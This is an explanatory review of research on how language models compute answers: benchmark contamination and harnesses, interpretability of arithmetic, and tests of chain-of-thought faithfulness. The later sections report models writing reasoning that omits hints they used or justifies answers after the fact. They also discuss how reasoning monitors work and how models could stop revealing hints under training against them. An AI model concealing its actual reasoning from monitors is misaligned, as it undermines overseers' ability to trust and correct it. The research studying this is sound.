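In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues kept a task the same and varied how likely the answer was as a piece of text. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Moving the letters back takes the same work whether the message is an ordinary sentence or a string of unrelated words, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was likely and 13% when it was unlikely. In a 2024 follow-up, the team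 found that OpenAI's o1 was a large improvement overall but still did better when the answer was likely.

A model could show this effect without recalling whole answers. Someone reading smudged handwriting uses the letters she can make out and guesses the rest from what people usually write. A model with an unreliable decoding procedure could do the same. If so, the effect should shrink as the procedure gets more reliable.

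Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect for how common a language is. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, they corrected the GSM-Symbolic templates and translated them into 15 languages, which gave 30,000 questions with matching steps. Open models did better in languages with more text on the web. A model with 32 billion parameters did about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion did in English. The gaps between common and rare languages were smaller for larger models and those that used extended reasoning, but they did not disappear.

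### Contamination and new questions

Contamination means that test questions or their answers are in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid because developers train models on huge collections of web pages, and people post popular tests online. Rewritten tests can become contaminated too, since anyone can now train a model on GSM-Symbolic's published questions.

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem in *BeyondBench* by having a program generate new questions for every test. The benchmark covers 44 tasks, such as sorting, Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, and checks each answer by calculation. They put the number of possible questions per task at more than 10¹⁵. Even if a training set contained 10¹² of a task's questions, the chance that it included a given new one would be less than one in a thousand.

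But a model can sometimes answer a new question by adapting a memorised solution. Part of the variety in the Tower of Hanoi questions comes from relabelling the pegs, and a model that has memorised the standard list of moves only has to swap the labels. Srivastava and colleagues say their test guards against memorised questions, and count learning a general method from similar problems as a genuine skill.

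On the hardest tasks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56% and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B averaged 27%. The tasks are also much harder than school maths, so these scores don't show that the models' better results elsewhere came from recall. Showing that would require old and new questions of equal difficulty.

Faulty checks can distort a score, just as contamination can. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, was a standard test of programming until OpenAI audited it in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the company examined 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems (16% of the whole set), had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Because the faulty checks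 lowered scores while prior exposure raised them, a score alone couldn't show how well a model programs.

### Learning the rules of a new game

The base-9 test gives the new rule in the prompt, whereas solvers have to discover the rules in ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver works out the change and applies it to another grid. Version 2, from 2025, uses harder puzzles that often combine several rules. Version 3, from March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and how to win.

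ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes trials of version 3 with about 500 members of the public, whom the organisers didn't select for skill at puzzles. People can solve all the games, though not necessarily every person solved every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it.

Scores on version 1 rose from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026. Scores on version 3 rose within months. The best model scored about 0.5% when version 3 launched in March, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on the standard setup in September.

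On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9% on a different setup. A harness is the software that passes the state of the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to compress long conversations. The scores also depend on how much reasoning the model does:

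| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. So a model's score on the Standard harness depends heavily on how well it can summarise its own progress. That is a useful skill, but a low score doesn't show that a model can't learn new rules. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

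The adapter doesn't contain the rules of any game, so it is fair to credit Astra with learning them. It also brings the test closer to the conditions for human players, who can remember what they tried and why. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same interface. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

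Other harnesses add more. PRO-LONG, for example, let Astra write and run code, and Astra built programs such as a maze solver. These programs did some of the searching, so the result reflects the model and its tools together. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a nearly perfect score for Opus 5 with the company's own harness. A vendor's claim about its own product deserves less weight than ARC Prize's results, but it still suggests that the harness matters a great deal.

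Astra probably didn't succeed by recall. ARC Prize doesn't publish the games it used for these scores, and with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Practice on similar games may well have helped, as it would help a person. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is generally intelligent, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

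Jaeger and colleagues argued that no algorithm can turn a vague situation into a definite problem. Astra did this on a small scale when it worked out what the player had to do in each game. But a designer had already chosen the goal, and the games allowed only a few kinds of action.

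## What training produces and what is found inside models

Testing a model on new questions can show that it worked out an answer, but rarely how. Researchers with a copy of the model can use software to record and change every number in every layer, but the numbers have no labels. Each of the 32 layers in Llama 3 8B, a small model by current standards, outputs 4,096 numbers for each token, and the model's developers don't know what any of them stand for.

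### How to read a network

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studies how Llama 3 8B and three other open models do arithmetic, such as 226 − 68 = 158, in a single pass.

To find where the answer first appears, the researchers used probes. A probe is a simple program trained to predict a quantity, here the answer, from a model's internal numbers. The probes were accurate only at the last position of the prompt, and only from about layer 16 onwards. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

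To find out which parts the model does use, researchers change them. Nikankin and colleagues ran the model on another problem, such as 21 + 17, and recorded the output of one layer. They then ran it on 226 − 68 and replaced that layer's output with the recorded one. If this makes 158 less likely and 38 more likely, the layer affects the answer. This is called patching. A cruder method is to set a part's output to zero or to its average value.

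A circuit is the set of parts in a model that matter for a task. Nikankin and colleagues tested the circuit they found by disabling the rest of the model, and the circuit alone kept 96% of the model's performance. They used only problems that the model already got right, so the figure doesn't measure how well the circuit explains the model's mistakes.

### Adding on a clock

These methods work best on a small network that does only one thing. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition that wraps around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12, so 100 + 50 = 150 − 113 = 37. Training used 30% of the 12,769 possible questions (113 × 113), and the network eventually answered nearly all the others correctly, so it had not just memorised answers.

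It adds by turning numbers into angles. On a clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Their sum is 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, so it points to 2 o'clock without an extra step to wrap past 12.

The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine. If w is the angle for one unit, the network's layers combine the two inputs using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

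and a similar one for the sine. It then gives every possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each candidate c, so they can be part of the output weights. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the score is highest when c equals a + b after wrapping. For 9 + 5 on an ordinary clock, candidate 2 scores 1, candidate 3 scores 0.87 and candidate 8 scores −1.

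With 113 numbers, a single angle doesn't separate the candidates well enough. The network mainly uses five angles, equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 full turns divided by 113. For 100 + 50, the score from the first angle is 1 for the right answer, 37, and 0.998 for 45. If all five angles have equal weight, the total is 5 for 37 and only about 1.4 for 45, because two of the other angles give 45 negative scores.

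The evidence that the network works this way is unusually good. Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of its 512 neurons with formulas made of sines and cosines, and its accuracy didn't change. The network did clearly worse when they removed any of the five angles from its output, and slightly better when they removed everything else.

### From memorising to a general method

Training went through three phases. For about the first 1,400 rounds, the network memorised its examples. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the clock method, but it still answered new questions badly because the memorised answers interfered. Its answers to new questions became accurate only in the last phase, when it lost what it had memorised. This sudden improvement, long after the network had reached perfect scores on the training examples, is called grokking.

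The network switched to the clock method only when training included weight decay or something similar. Weight decay pushes all weights towards zero, which favours the clock method because it needs smaller weights than a store of memorised answers. With enough training examples there was no delay, and the network improved on old and new questions together.

Testing only a network's answers can be misleading. Someone who tested this network after 5,000 rounds would have concluded that it could only memorise, although the general method was already forming inside it.

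Other networks learn the same task differently. In the "pizza" method, a network roughly averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) cites evidence that one small network can contain several methods. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found that changing the training settings changed the circuits networks learned. So even a complete explanation of one network doesn't show how another network adds.

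### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Large language models are much harder to analyse. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, developed a method called attribution graphs using an 18-layer model. The method replaces parts of the model with an approximation made of "features", each active for a recognisable kind of input, and shows which features affect which others on a given prompt. Anthropic's researchers then used it to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models, calculates 36 + 59.

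Researchers found two parallel paths in a language model adding 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the answer: a feature for adding roughly 36 to roughly 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path computes the last digit: a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the rough estimate is enough to pick out 95, the one closest to 92.

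When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools: 6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. The graph contained no carry. This mismatch isn't very surprising, since Claude learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, while training separately shaped how it adds. It had also answered in one word, so it had no written steps to report. People are also often wrong about how they do quick sums.

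The last-digit feature was also active in other contexts. One was a list of references, where Claude had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead. This is strong evidence that Claude uses the feature to add and hasn't just memorised the answer to 36 + 59.

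Claude can also use a sum as an intermediate result. To complete the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", it has to produce 27 without writing 9 first. The features for 4 + 5 make 9 a more likely output, but when the context shows more to calculate, they also activate features that use the 9 in the multiplication.

### Many narrow rules

Nikankin and colleagues found something similar in open models, with many more than two paths. In the later half of Llama 3 8B, they found that about 200 neurons in each layer, or 1.5%, were enough for each of the four basic arithmetic operations. Most of these neurons each follow a simple rule. One becomes active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to whether a number is even or falls within some range.

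Suppose that three such rules apply to 226 − 68. The first slightly raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, the second does the same for answers that end in 8, and the third for answers from 140 to 165. Each rule alone allows several answers, but only 158 fits all three, so it gets the highest total score and the model outputs it.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the most important neurons to a type of rule. When they disabled all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and less on other problems. The remaining rules often still produced the right answer.

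These results also rule out a lookup table with a separate entry for every addition problem. Llama 3 8B represents each number up to 1,000 as a single token, which allows about 500,000 different addition problems with answers in that range. The 3,200 neurons most important for addition handle these problems using patterns that each apply to many of them.

Unlike the small network, a large model may never switch to a cleaner method. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved copies of another model, Pythia-6.9B, from different stages of its training. The heuristics already accounted for most of the accuracy of the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, and they developed gradually from there. But the researchers chose the types of rule by looking at patterns they could recognise, so they may have missed a more systematic method.

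### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about almost the same models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, they argue that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add with a version of the clock method.

They found that these models represent a number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix. The circle that repeats every 10 gives the last digit. In the sum 36 + 59, 36 is at 216° on that circle and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is the same position as 180° and stands for 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, the two angles add up to 342°, which stands for 95.

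To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum given to GPT-J, then replaced the model's internal values for the new number with a helix for the original number. The helix has only nine components, but it raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied all 4,096 internal values. A curve built from powers of the number, also with nine components, raised the score by only 3.09.

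They also traced the addition through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, brings the two helices to the last position, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. They couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suspect it uses the cosine identity but haven't shown this, so the claim that these models use the clock method is less certain than it is for the network Nanda and colleagues studied.

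The two findings conflict less than their titles suggest, because the helix describes how the models represent numbers and the heuristics describe what single neurons do with them. A neuron that responds to part of the ten-number circle will be active for sums with a particular last digit, and Nikankin and colleagues would count it as a heuristic. One that responds to part of the hundred-number circle will be active for a range of sums.

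The helix may also explain why Claude has a rough path and an exact one. On the circle that repeats every 100 numbers, one unit is 3.6°, so an error of 10° changes the answer by almost 3. On the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, one unit is 36°, so the same error doesn't change the last digit. This is a guess about Claude, since the helix results come from other models.

The two explanations still conflict, because Kantamneni and Tegmark's requires the model to compute the sum as a single internal quantity before producing the answer. If Nikankin and colleagues are right that the rules are independent, there may be no such quantity, only many partial results that favour the same answer. The patching results support an internal sum in GPT-J, but the evidence is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the same model could use other methods besides the clock. Their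 helix also explains multiplication and division less well than addition, whereas Nikankin and colleagues studied all four operations.

### How much of a model these studies explain

These findings all concern short sums that a model answers in a single pass. GPT-J dates from 2021 and gets only 80.5% of two-digit sums right. The models in both studies store a number such as 226 as one token, whereas Google's Gemma 2 9B splits it into digits and must need further steps to combine them. Current frontier models are much larger and can write out long calculations, so they may add in other ways.

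The attribution graphs are incomplete too. They show how features affect one another but not why attention moves information between positions. In some of Anthropic's other experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers had to strengthen features far beyond their normal level to change the output, which suggests they had found only part of the mechanism.

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried to cover more of a model by automating the work. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write short Python programs that predict where each attention head gets its information, then replaced the heads' own attention with the programs' predictions. When they did this for a quarter of the heads in three language models, the models' predictions of text got worse by as little as 16% on average, on a standard measure.

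That is impressive for about $150 worth of programs, but many of the replaced heads may have contributed little to the model's output. A large share of GPT-2's heads attend mainly to the first token of the text. In the small model TinyLlama, deleting heads did no more harm than replacing them until about a quarter were gone. For 96% of GPT-2's heads, the best match was a program that Claude had written for a different head, so a good match doesn't prove that the program describes the head's function. The programs also predict only where a head attends, not what the model does with the information.

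### Whether this counts as adding

The small clock network passes Chalmers's test, which requires a system's parts to match the parts of the procedure and to change as the procedure's rules require. The network's internal numbers correspond to angles, and they combine correctly for nearly all 12,769 input pairs.

The two paths in Claude also make up a procedure, though not the one taught in schools. One path estimates the sum, the other works out its last digit, and Claude chooses the number with that last digit that is closest to the estimate. For two-digit numbers, this always gives the right answer if the estimate is off by less than 5. When researchers changed the last-digit feature, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if Claude follows this procedure. Claude uses a memorised table for single digits, but children do too, so this would be an odd reason to deny that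 Claude is adding.

Combining a rough estimate with a last-digit rule is a real way to compute short sums, but it isn't a general method of addition, because it doesn't extend to longer numbers as carrying does. For 347 + 268 = 615, the estimate has to be between 610 and 620. For two ten-digit numbers, it has to be within 5 of a sum in the billions, and a system that can do that has nearly solved the problem. A model could add more paths for the middle digits, but it would need new ones for each extra digit, whereas carrying repeats one small step however long the numbers are.

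The many rules that Llama 3 8B uses for arithmetic don't always give the right answer. Its errors look more like arithmetic done unreliably than like some other function, one that usually agrees with arithmetic, computed reliably. Nikankin and colleagues expected to find too few rules for the problems that the model got wrong. They found slightly more than for the problems it got right, but in total these rules raised the correct answer's score a little less.

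### Learning a procedure from written steps

A model that writes down its steps can avoid this limit if training teaches it a step it can repeat. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (Ben Slama and Armetta, 2026) cites earlier findings that a simple neural network has difficulty learning multiplication from questions and answers alone, without written steps, and that language models do better at arithmetic with numbers that are common in their training text.

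Ben Slama and Armetta trained Llama 3.2 3B on four small tasks: multiplying two digits, adding a carry, picking out a digit and attaching a digit to the front of a number. They then trained it on complete calculations. For 5,847 × 2, the model multiplies 7 by 2, writes 4 and carries 1, then multiplies 4 by 2, adds the carry to get 9, and so on until it reaches 11,694. They report that this training made the model much better at carrying out the procedure and at generalising. But they chose the steps, so the model didn't have to discover the procedure itself.

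*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proved that ordinary training can teach a one-layer transformer to track five shuffled cups with a chain of thought. Earlier proofs had shown only that suitable weights exist. The model reads clauses such as "b = +a, c = −b, a = −1" and writes out the values one at a time: a is −1, so b is −1, so c is 1. In the cups version, each value is a position and each clause applies a shuffle.

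How far a model's skill extends beyond the training length depends on the task. A model trained on short lists can handle much longer ones when only one move leads from any given position to another, as with turns of a six-position dial. When several moves lead from one position to the same new position, irrelevant clauses draw some of the model's attention away from the relevant one, and the skill extends only to a fixed multiple of the training length. With five cups, for example, 24 of the 120 shuffles move a ball from position 1 to position 3.

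Huang and colleagues get around this by having the model solve lists longer than those it was trained on, then training it on its own solutions. Each round doubles the length it can handle, so eight rounds take it from 4 shuffles to 1,024. Training a model on its own output can reinforce its mistakes, but here each new length is short enough for the model to solve reliably before it trains on the results. The proof closes part of the gap between what a transformer can express and what it can learn, but it covers only a very simple transformer on artificial tasks, up to a maximum length that depends on the setting.

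*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) explains why a model can learn long chains of steps from few examples. If each step depends only on the last few tokens, there are far fewer possible steps than complete chains. With five cups, there are 5 × 120 = 600 combinations of a position and a shuffle, but about 10²⁰⁸ different sequences of 100 shuffles. A model that has learned the 600 combinations can follow any of the sequences. In some of the paper's experiments, transformers learned to reproduce over 95% of all possible chains after seeing about one in 100 billion of them.

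This worked only when the pattern was visible in the text. When Nadgir and colleagues disguised the same chains by relabelling the tokens differently in each part, the transformers needed many more examples. They seem to have learned each disguised step separately rather than the simpler underlying rules.

Nadgir and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small chatbot, to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. One version wrote out the new equation after every operation, so each step depended only on recent text. Another listed the operations without the resulting equations. The first version got both the answers and the steps right more often, while the second did no better than a model trained to answer without reasoning.

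The result was different when the researchers inserted random operations, such as adding 5 to both sides, into the models' reasoning. These operations don't change the solution, but a model that follows its written steps has to undo them. With a 30% chance of an insertion at each operation, the version that wrote out every equation got 190 answers right and the other version got 428. The other version probably did better because its answers depended less on the steps it had written.

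## Tests of whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A model that writes out 347 × 268 line by line may get the total by adding those lines. Or it may work out the total internally and write lines that lead up to it, and the text could be the same in both cases. A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. Researchers test this by planting clues in the question, damaging the steps, or removing them. The results are for particular trained models and differ a lot between easy and hard problems.

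### Clues that the reasoning leaves out

In a hint test, researchers ask a multiple-choice question and put an answer in the prompt. The prompt might say that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, or include code that accepts only "A". If the model switches to A, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models wrote plausible reasoning that left out influences on their answers. Anthropic tested newer reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). According to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), the rate at which those models mentioned hints they had used was often below 20%, though it was much higher in some settings.

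*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning without any planted hints. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter, giving a different argument each time. Something other than the stated arguments must have biased the model towards "yes".

As *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, Turpin's experiment shows that the question can affect the answer without going through the chain of thought ("CoT"), but it doesn't show that the steps do nothing. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, add that an incomplete account needn't be false, since any short text about billions of operations leaves out nearly all of them. When they let models generate more tokens, mentions of the hint rose as high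 as 90% in some settings.

A model can also use these hints, such as "the answer is A", without writing any reasoning, so its failure to mention one is poor evidence about whether it writes down the steps of a calculation.

### Cutting and corrupting the steps

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' chains of thought short, added mistakes to the steps and paraphrased the text, as *Lie to Me* (2026) describes. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), models could still reach the correct answer after early stopping or an inserted error. A correct answer after an inserted error could mean that the model ignored the step or that it corrected the mistake.

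*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tests how pushing a model towards one answer affects the steps it writes. The researchers found a pattern in the internal numbers of Google's small Gemma 2 models that corresponds to answering yes, and added it while a model was writing. On one question about sport, the model had stated a true premise and answered correctly without the added pattern. With it, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and gave the opposite answer.

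This looks like a justification written to fit an answer, but the researchers changed the model's internal numbers while it wrote its reasoning, so the change may have produced the false premise, which then led to the answer. Reasoning written after the fact is most plausible on tasks where writing out the steps barely changes the model's score. Gemma 2 9B scored 87.4% at spotting anachronisms without a chain of thought and 87.8% with one, while its score on logical deduction rose from 65.4% to 89.6%.

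Researchers can also corrupt the steps that a model learns from. Subbarao Kambhampati's group reported in 2025 that models trained on irrelevant or wrong steps can still answer well. If so, a correct answer is little evidence that the steps before it make sense. The model may still need those steps, because the extra tokens could help in ways unrelated to their literal meaning.

The wording of a chain of thought can also mislead. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines the word "wait", which reasoning models often write before they reconsider a step. In 18 training runs on models that hardly ever wrote the word, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on a maths test by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet "wait" stayed very rare in 17 of the runs. Models mostly pick up the word from training texts that contain it, so counting it is a bad way to measure how much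 a model reasons.

### Answering at once

The most direct test is to make the model answer without writing any steps. Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions that require several facts in sequence. One question was to name the state flower of the Nth state to join the US, where N is the age at which Alexander Pushkin died. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod. Greenblatt chose combinations that models were unlikely to have memorised, and a model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5%.

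GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-fact questions and 3.9% of the three-fact questions. Newer models did much better, especially when the prompt included filler, meaning tokens with no content such as dots or the numbers from 1 to 300. Brauer and colleagues measured the same effect on other tasks. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
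| Two facts in sequence | Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 |
| Two facts in sequence | Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 |
| Three facts in sequence | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Three facts in sequence | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 | 34 |
| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21 | 24 |
| Sum of two facts | Kimi K2.5 | 39 | 48 |
| Chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31 | 61 |
| Chain of equations | Kimi K2.5 | 31 | 46 |

In an equation problem, the model might have to find 3da − 79 given that ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21. It has to work out that da is 81 and then that the answer is 164, without writing 81 down.

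On four-fact questions, every model Greenblatt tested did about as well as chance. But when the prompt contained tables of all the relevant facts and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 made three lookups in a row perfectly and four with over 75% accuracy. The failure on four-fact questions therefore doesn't reflect a fixed limit on the number of steps. Much of the difficulty seems to be recalling the facts from the model's weights.

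Whether a model needs written steps also depends on how it learned the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without written steps, the models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one from their earlier training.

Each extra step lowers accuracy in mathematics too. In Greenblatt's tests, Opus 4.5 correctly added two recalled numbers 85.7% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. When the question asked for the chemical element whose atomic number was the sum, they scored 7.3% and 36.0%. Gemini's scores are less certain because Google doesn't let users turn its reasoning off. Greenblatt used a workaround, but a few answers may still have involved hidden reasoning.

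Results like these depend on how researchers suppress the reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.5 scored 2% on maths without a chain of thought and 96% with one, and concludes that the model can't function without written steps. But without them it also scored 3% at judging whether a text was positive or negative, where guessing should give about 50%. Such a low score suggests the model wasn't returning usable answers, although the researchers tried three prompts to rule this out. Brauer and colleagues instead started the model's output with an empty reasoning section, and it got 39% of the two-fact sums right.

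### What a model can do with dots

Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from replacing a chain of thought with dots. Pfau and colleagues showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that small transformers can learn to use such filler, but only after special training on steps that a model can carry out in parallel. The models in the table had no such training.

A row of dots can't replace written steps in general, because a dot is the same whatever the model has computed and so can't carry a result into the next pass as a written 81 does. The dots give the model more positions to work on in parallel, but its number of layers still limits how many operations it can do in sequence. In an April 2026 risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic likewise concludes that computation over filler must be almost entirely parallel.

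Brauer and colleagues looked inside DeepSeek V3 as it added two numbers it had to recall, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing.

To check whether the model used this information, they copied the internal values at 100 dots from one problem into another that added the same number to a different fact. The model then gave the first problem's exact answer in 13% of cases. On average, copying the values raised that answer from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, so the dots affected the result.

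When a model does better with a long chain of thought, some of the gain could therefore come from the extra positions rather than the words. But Brauer and colleagues found a difference between dots and written reasoning on the equation problems. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as in an ordinary single pass, but spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it, as one would expect if the written steps were part of the calculation.

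### Mathematics and knowledge questions

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, compared direct answers with written reasoning in three open models. These are the scores, in per cent, on the school maths problems of GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects:

| Model | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, with steps | MMLU, direct | MMLU, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
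| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.1 | 91.1 | 74.1 | 78.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.8 | 73.6 | 68.8 | 71.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 39.9 | 93.8 | 82.0 | 84.4 |

On two maths tests, written steps added 54 to 68 points. On MMLU and a set of school science questions, they added 0 to 4.6 points. Kurtulush explains the difference by labelling the maths tests "P-complete", meaning among the hardest problems in P, and the knowledge tests TC0.

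Labeling the questions by complexity class doesn't work, because a complexity class covers inputs of every length, but a fixed table could hold the answers to all 800 questions in a test. The labels were also hard to apply in practice. When a language model independently classified the questions, it agreed with Kurtulush's more detailed label for only 1.5% of the science questions. The theorem that inspired the study guarantees failure only for prompts of at least 10^(10³⁴) tokens, and Kurtulush accepts that it doesn't apply to real prompts.

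The same pattern appears when GSM8K problems are grouped by their number of calculations instead of by the labels. Without written steps, Qwen 2.5 32B correctly answered about 54% of problems with up to three calculations, 18% of those with four to six, and one of the 14 longest. With written steps, it answered more than 91% correctly in every group. Written steps helped about as much on GSM-Symbolic's altered problems, so recalled answers don't explain the gain.

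The design can't separate the effect of the steps' content from the effect of the extra computation that comes with more tokens, as Kurtulush acknowledges. A third condition with filler of the same length would have helped separate the two. The programming results also need checking, because Qwen 2.5 32B's direct score is 62.2% overall, but the breakdown by difficulty implies about 16%.

Several things could explain the small gains on knowledge questions. A model can't recall a fact it never learned, however much it writes. Direct scores on the science questions were already 82% to 95%, which left little room to improve, and the models had probably seen some of the questions in training. Kurtulush cites an earlier analysis by Sprague and colleagues, which traced 95% of the gain on MMLU to questions where the question or the response contained an equals sign, so even on that test written steps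 helped mainly with calculation.

### When the steps have to carry the work

If a problem is too hard for a single pass and the model solves it with a chain of thought, something in the written tokens must have helped. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the research organisation METR tested whether people can identify it by reading the chain of thought. METR used maths problems that the model had failed in ten out of ten tries, with whole-number answers that are hard to guess, and added a clue that took work to decode. One clue gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of Latin. The line has 54 characters, so the answer was 4,056.

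METR counted a clue as requiring a chain of thought if the model gave the clue's solution a probability of 1% or less when answering immediately. In 21,272 runs with such clues, researchers found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. Another model, which saw the reasoning but not the clue, identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't.

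This is strong evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B wrote readable steps when they needed them. But the models often ignored clues, so METR used an unnatural prompt to make them use the clues reliably, which may also have made them mention the clues more often. People reviewed only the runs that an automatic judge had flagged as unfaithful, so they would not have seen any unfaithful runs that the judge missed. Even runs with difficult clues often failed the stricter test of whether the model mentioned using the clue.

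In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot (2026) found a similar divide in 11 models. With a simple hint, GPT-5.5 silently chose the hinted answer 38 percentage points more often than it chose that answer without a hint. With hints that needed decoding, the largest increase for any model was 5 points. But some models may have ignored the harder hints, so the small increases don't prove that they needed written steps to use them.

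Which problems need written steps also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could decode hints such as "(381 × 350) mod 4" in a single pass, while most of the others couldn't. This doesn't require the full multiplication, because 381 and 350 leave remainders of 1 and 2 when divided by 4, so their product leaves a remainder of 2. As models improve, they may no longer need to write out steps for problems that once required them. Even when models could decode a hint silently, they mentioned it more than 70% of the time, but Dhoot warns that they could stop doing so if developers trained them against monitors that read their reasoning.

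### Steps that are necessary but misleading

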